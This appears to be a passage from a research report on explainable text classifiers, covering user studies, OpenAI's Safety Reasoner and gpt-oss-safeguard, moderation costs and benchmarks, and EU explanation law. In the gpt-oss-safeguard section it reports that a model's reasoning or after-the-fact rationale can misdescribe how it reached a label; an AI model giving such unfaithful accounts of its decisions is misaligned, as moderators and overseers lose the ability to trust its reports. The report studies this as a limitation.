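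About a third of the people who could edit never did. When Bogani and colleagues excluded them, accuracy on birds rose to 86%, significantly above the 79% for people given only the label. This comparison favours editing, because people who try the controls may also be more attentive. The researchers reply that the same exclusion made no difference on emails. That weakens the objection, but attention could matter more for unfamiliar birds.

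The display also simplified the calculation. The model used a score between −1 and 1 for each factor, but participants saw a blue or grey box. Clicking a box replaced its score with the opposite extreme, so clicking a grey box with a score of −0.1 would change the total much less than clicking an identical-looking box with a score of −0.9 and the same weight.

Seeing the factors didn't make people trust the model more. People who used the editing feature agreed less with the claim that the model could outperform a novice than people who saw only its label. Their lower trust may be reasonable, since the model was wrong on a fifth of the items.

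### When a reason makes the answer easier to check

The difference between the LSAT arguments and the email factors suggests that explanations cause less over-reliance when they are easy to check and show evidence on both sides. Each LSAT argument defended one answer, and judging it took the same kind of reasoning as answering the question. A reader can check in a few seconds whether an email asks for a reply. Some of the six factors also counted against the model's label, so people could notice missing or conflicting evidence as well as evidence in favour.

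Free-text reasons can be easy to check too. When asked in the experiment by Joshi and colleagues whether Alan Greenspan had lived through at least 13 presidencies, the model gave his year of birth and listed the presidents, which a reader could count. Another question was whether the rapper 50 Cent got along with Jeffrey Atkins. The reason given was that Atkins had recorded with him and had a reputation as a good friend. The correct answer is no, and although the reason sounds relevant, nothing in it would help a reader find that out.

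For the truck pair, the explanation "leaning over a truck implies touching it" could improve or worsen a reader's decision. A careful reader can question the assumption because it is written down, but a hurried reader may accept a claim they would not have thought of themselves.

People also catch errors more easily when they know the subject well. Book reviews were an exception to the pattern that Bansal and colleagues found. When the model was wrong, explaining its label improved people's accuracy by 5% compared with showing its confidence. Most people working alone got those reviews right, so participants using the model may have noticed a few obvious mistakes and learned to rely on it less. They also got immediate feedback on every answer, unlike participants in the 2026 experiments.

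Bansal and colleagues also tried to discourage blind agreement with the model. When the model's confidence was low, their interface highlighted evidence for the other label as well. In one example, the model wrongly labeled a book review positive with 62.7% confidence, and the interface marked both the most positive sentence and the most negative one. People agreed with the model less often when its confidence was low, but they still had to work out the right label themselves, and their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

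## Why few such classifiers are in use

Experiments have not shown that explanations reliably improve people's decisions, so a company needs another reason to build a classifier around them. Few companies seem to have found one. This is inferred from how few cases are documented, because nobody has counted these classifiers and most companies don't publish how theirs work.

### What is in use

Content moderation is the best-documented field. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, studied Bluesky, a social network whose posts and moderation labels are public. Its moderation service mainly uses nine labels. Software from the supplier Hive assigns six, including those for pornography and self-harm, and human moderators assign the other three, for rudeness, intolerance and threats. There is no documented use of a mediating explanation in choosing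 any of these labels.

OpenAI uses something closer to a glass-box classifier. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes Safety Reasoner, a tool the company runs on its own products. The tool takes a written policy and a piece of content, generates reasoning about how the policy applies, then generates a decision. It checks images and videos while they are being generated. For biology and self-harm, small classifiers first pick out content on the subject, and Safety Reasoner reviews only what they select.

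Safety Reasoner still has access to the content when it generates its decision, so its reasoning can influence the label without determining it. This is the text-plus-explanation arrangement, with no bottleneck. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a moderation model in which the reasoning has an even smaller formal role. The model outputs a label, a probability and its reasoning together, and a threshold on the probability determines whether the content counts as a violation.

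Clinical coding (assigning standard diagnosis codes to medical notes), complaint handling and fraud review have no comparably documented case. Tools in these fields may well show users reasons. A coding tool might highlight "shortness of breath" in a discharge letter, and a fraud tool might list the suspicious details of a claim. But the same highlighting could come from a classifier that received only the highlighted phrase or from a black box explained afterwards by LIME. There are no public figures for how many of these tools use a mediating explanation or how many decisions depend on one.

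### gpt-oss-safeguard

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open version of Safety Reasoner, in two sizes with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. Of the widely available models, it is the most similar to an explain-then-predict classifier. A developer writes a policy, such as a rule against fake product reviews, and the model classifies texts under it. The developer can change the rule by editing the policy, without retraining the model.

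OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares the models on an internal test and two public datasets.

| Model | Right under every policy (%) | 2022 moderation set, F1 (%) | ToxicChat, F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3 | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6 | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2 | 82.8 | 81.3 |
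| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the extra training | 32.5 | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b, without the extra training | 32.1 | 78.7 | 75.9 |

The scores in the first column understate the model's accuracy on individual policies. The model receives several policies at once, and its answer for a text counts as correct only if it is right under all of them. If there were ten policies and the errors were independent, a model that was right about 92.6% of the time on each would score 46.3%. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies. It acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard.

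OpenAI also warns that the reasoning can contain hallucinated content, including wording that doesn't reflect the developer's policy, because it put no direct training pressure on the content of the reasoning. A moderator might therefore read a confident reference to a rule the platform doesn't have. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgments, so a correct label would earn the reward even if the reasoning misdescribed how the model reached it.

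*LPG* (2026) describes another policy-based classifier and a related problem. When a model reasons in free form, it tends to use the written policy only superficially and rely on ideas of safety from earlier training. It could then cite the platform's rule while classifying text by a different standard. *LPG* therefore restricts the reasoning to a fixed template with three stages.

A developer can also ask gpt-oss-safeguard for a short rationale in its output. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends having the model label the content first, then briefly justify the label. In the guide's example, the output reports a violation, lists the rules, and then gives the rationale "Content compares a protected class to animals, which is dehumanizing." The model's reasoning comes before the label and can affect it, but this rationale comes after the label and can't. If a platform stores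 only the output, its moderators will see the rationale but not the reasoning.

Discord was among the early testers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, and Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard* describes how to run the model through the company's any-guardrail tool. This shows that the model is available, but not that it is widely used. Anyone can download it and run it privately, so even OpenAI may not know how many classifiers depend on it.

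### A million items a day

OpenAI names time and computing power as the model's other main limit. In some of OpenAI's recent launches, safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of total computing. Another company could estimate its costs from OpenRouter's prices for *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*, which are $0.075 per million input tokens (words or parts of words) and $0.30 per million output tokens.

Suppose a platform checks a million items a day. Each check uses a 500-token policy, which is within the range OpenAI recommends, and a 100-token post. Suppose also that the model generates 500 tokens of reasoning and answer. The daily cost is then:

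input = 1,000,000 × 600 × $0.075 / 1,000,000 = $45

output = 1,000,000 × 500 × $0.30 / 1,000,000 = $150

The total is $195 a day, or about $71,000 a year, which is small for a platform of that size. Five-token answers without reasoning would cut this to $46.50 a day, so the reasoning makes each check about four times as expensive.

The cost rises quickly with longer policies or larger models. Majumdar and colleagues counted 3,014 words in Bluesky's policy and 26,298 in Meta's. Meta's policy is roughly 35,000 tokens, and sending all of it with every item would cost about $2,800 a day, or $1,500 with OpenRouter's discount for repeated text. A policy that long is also far longer than OpenAI recommends. Majumdar and colleagues spent between $17 and $63 each time they ran a leading commercial model on their 4,000 posts, which could include images. That is roughly $4,000 to $16,000 per million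 posts.

Delay is harder to avoid. At the 460 tokens per second that OpenRouter lists, 500 tokens take about 1.1 seconds to generate. That hardly matters for a complaint that someone will read tomorrow, but it matters for a chat message that can't appear until the check is finished.

Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, measured how fast and how accurately 24 systems detected harmful prompts. These three were statistically tied for the best detection rate:

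| System | Harmful prompts detected (%) | Harmless prompts flagged (%) | Seconds per prompt | Cost per million prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, a specialised classifier | 94.9 | 0.0 | 0.19 | $129, or $4 in large batches |
| gpt-oss-120b, a general model | 93.5 | 0.3 | 0.72 | $64 |
| Ministral 3B, a general model | 92.9 | 1.7 | 0.43 | $29 |

The specialised classifier was the fastest, but whether it was also the cheapest depended on how it ran. The prompts were clear-cut, which probably favours small classifiers. They also didn't include a long policy, so these costs aren't directly comparable with the $195. Waibl and colleagues turned reasoning off or set it to the lowest level because they considered the extra cost and delay unjustified at the volumes such systems handle.

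Other developers have made similar choices. *CoPE* (2025) describes a small model that applies a written policy in under 0.2 seconds, too little time to generate several hundred tokens of reasoning. *AdaGuard* (2026) has a mode that reasons only when needed, reducing the model's output by about a third. *GMP* (2026), a moderation benchmark, suggests that cheaper models can handle most routine content.

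OpenAI's solution is to filter content with small classifiers and sometimes run Safety Reasoner in the background while the user continues. If the filter passed on 5% of the items in the worked example, the cost would fall from $195 to about $10 a day, plus the cost of the filter. But the black-box filter would label the other 95% without an explanation.

Computing costs are therefore a weak explanation for why so few companies use built-in explanations, and delay is a good explanation only for designs that generate text. Selecting a passage or computing a layer of named factors needn't take long. In Steerling-8B, for example, the concept layer has 4% of the parameters, and Madsen and colleagues calculate that this share would fall below 1% in the largest models.

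### Explanations, accuracy and concepts

Human explanations add to the cost of training, especially if only experts can write them. If a hospital needed 10,000 explanations for diagnosis codes, and each took a specialist two minutes at $60 an hour, the explanations would cost $20,000. Some would also need rewriting whenever the coding rules changed. This cost was a bigger obstacle in 2018 than it is now. Later models learned to write plausible explanations from around a hundred examples, and language models can write the examples themselves, though someone still has to check them.

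Lost accuracy matters more at scale. On a platform that classifies a million items a day, a drop of one percentage point means 10,000 more wrong labels daily. Classifiers with built-in explanations have often lost about that much or less on familiar text, but much more on unfamiliar text, which a live platform receives constantly.

Platforms don't choose a system on overall accuracy alone, and may care more about one kind of error. In a random sample of 1,000 Bluesky posts, Bluesky's moderation service caught only 12% of the harmful ones, while Gemini 3.5, given the full policy, caught 67%. But Bluesky's service flagged no harmless posts, whereas 45% of the posts Gemini flagged were harmless. At that rate, a million posts would produce nearly 15,000 wrong flags. The sample contained only 27 harmful posts, so these percentages are rough.

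The factors a concept bottleneck uses for one task rarely suit another. Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues expect their hate-speech method to work on other tasks with adapted adjectives, but a developer would have to adapt the list, score texts on it and retrain the final step. With gpt-oss-safeguard, a developer only has to rewrite the policy. Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues also found only a handful of earlier concept bottlenecks for text, so companies have had few to choose from.

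A general list of concepts, such as the one Madsen and colleagues built for Steerling-8B, could remove this problem. But their annotations cover more than a trillion tokens. Few companies that need a complaint classifier could annotate that much text, though they might be able to reuse the result.

### Why buyers can't tell the difference

A company comparing classifiers can measure accuracy, delay and price. *BELLS-O* covers 33 systems from 17 developers and reports detection, false alarms, delay and cost for its main comparisons. It doesn't measure faithfulness, for which there is no generally accepted test. A supplier that gave up a point of accuracy for a mediating explanation would therefore score lower on the measures buyers use and have no agreed way to show that the explanation is faithful.

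A general language model will explain any label on request. Majumdar and colleagues asked models to justify their decisions briefly and cite the relevant parts of Bluesky's policy. The citations were informative. Gemma 4 never cited about half of the policy's 177 rules. The rank correlation between how often Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 cited each rule was 0.82 when they chose the same label and 0.58 when they disagreed.

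A policy team could use this to find rules that need rewriting. But the same pattern would appear if each model chose a label first and then selected a rule to support it. This doesn't matter to many buyers, because they want a readable reason to show a moderator or a customer. General models can provide one without special training, which is probably the main reason demand for built-in explanations has stayed low.

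### What European law requires

A legal duty to use mediating explanations would change this, but none of the three main EU laws on explaining automated decisions imposes one.

Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them, at least when those decisions are fully automated and have legal or similarly significant effects. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment.

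The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell the customer how far the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. If the company claims the information is a trade secret, a data protection authority or a court has to weigh the competing interests.

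A post-hoc explanation can therefore satisfy the GDPR. One post-hoc method, which works on a black box, is to change the data and run the system again. But the words "actually applied" seem to rule out a plausible explanation unrelated to the decision. The reasons given by an explain-then-predict model could also fail this requirement. If the first network chose its reason because of an applicant's postcode, but the reason didn't mention the postcode, that reason would not explain how the system had used the applicant's data.

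The Digital Services Act applies more directly to content moderation. Under Article 17, a platform that removes or restricts a post generally has to give the user a statement of reasons. The statement must include the facts and circumstances the platform relied on, any use of automated means, the law or rule in question, and why the post breaks it. This duty applies however the platform reached its decision, so a platform could choose the label with a black-box classifier and write the statement afterwards, provided the statement is true.

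Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to clear and meaningful explanations of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that people consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must also have one of the Act's listed high-risk uses, such as filtering job applications. Ordinary content moderation isn't on the list, and the credit scoring entry exempts financial fraud detection. Because the right concerns the system's role in the decision, it doesn't require a readable step inside the classifier.

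The AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for this right. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The December 2027 date applies to the uses that Article 86 covers. Article 86 itself is in a different chapter, so it may formally have applied since August 2026. But it depends on rules for classifying systems as high-risk, which are in the postponed chapter, so people probably can't rely on the right before 2 December 2027.

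Article 13 of the same Act comes closer to regulating design. It requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. A concept bottleneck would be one way to do this, but the article does not require a particular method. None of the three laws contains a rule like the one Rudin suggested against black boxes in high-stakes decisions.

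### Could demand for audits change this?

*Explainable AI for the Human-Centric Development of NLP Models* (Mosca, 2024) describes opacity as a major obstacle to using large language models in society, especially in fields such as medicine. If so, glass-box classifiers could be sold in markets that are closed to black-box ones. Courts and regulators may also start asking for evidence that the stated reason for a decision was the one applied, and the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment gives them grounds to do so.

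Some evidence supports this view. OpenAI promotes gpt-oss-safeguard partly on the grounds that platforms can audit its decisions, and the resources OpenAI devotes to safety reasoning show that a company will accept a slower classifier when it sees a benefit. Using named concepts may also reduce accuracy only slightly, if the small, fixed penalty that Madsen and colleagues reported appears in other settings.

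So far, opacity has not stopped platforms from automating. Majumdar and colleagues note that disclosures under the Digital Services Act show major platforms increasingly relying on automation. OpenAI's spending is also weak evidence of demand for mediating explanations, because the benefit OpenAI emphasises is the ability to change a policy without retraining. A hospital or bank that wanted faithful explanations would still need a way to verify them before paying more for a classifier advertised as providing them.
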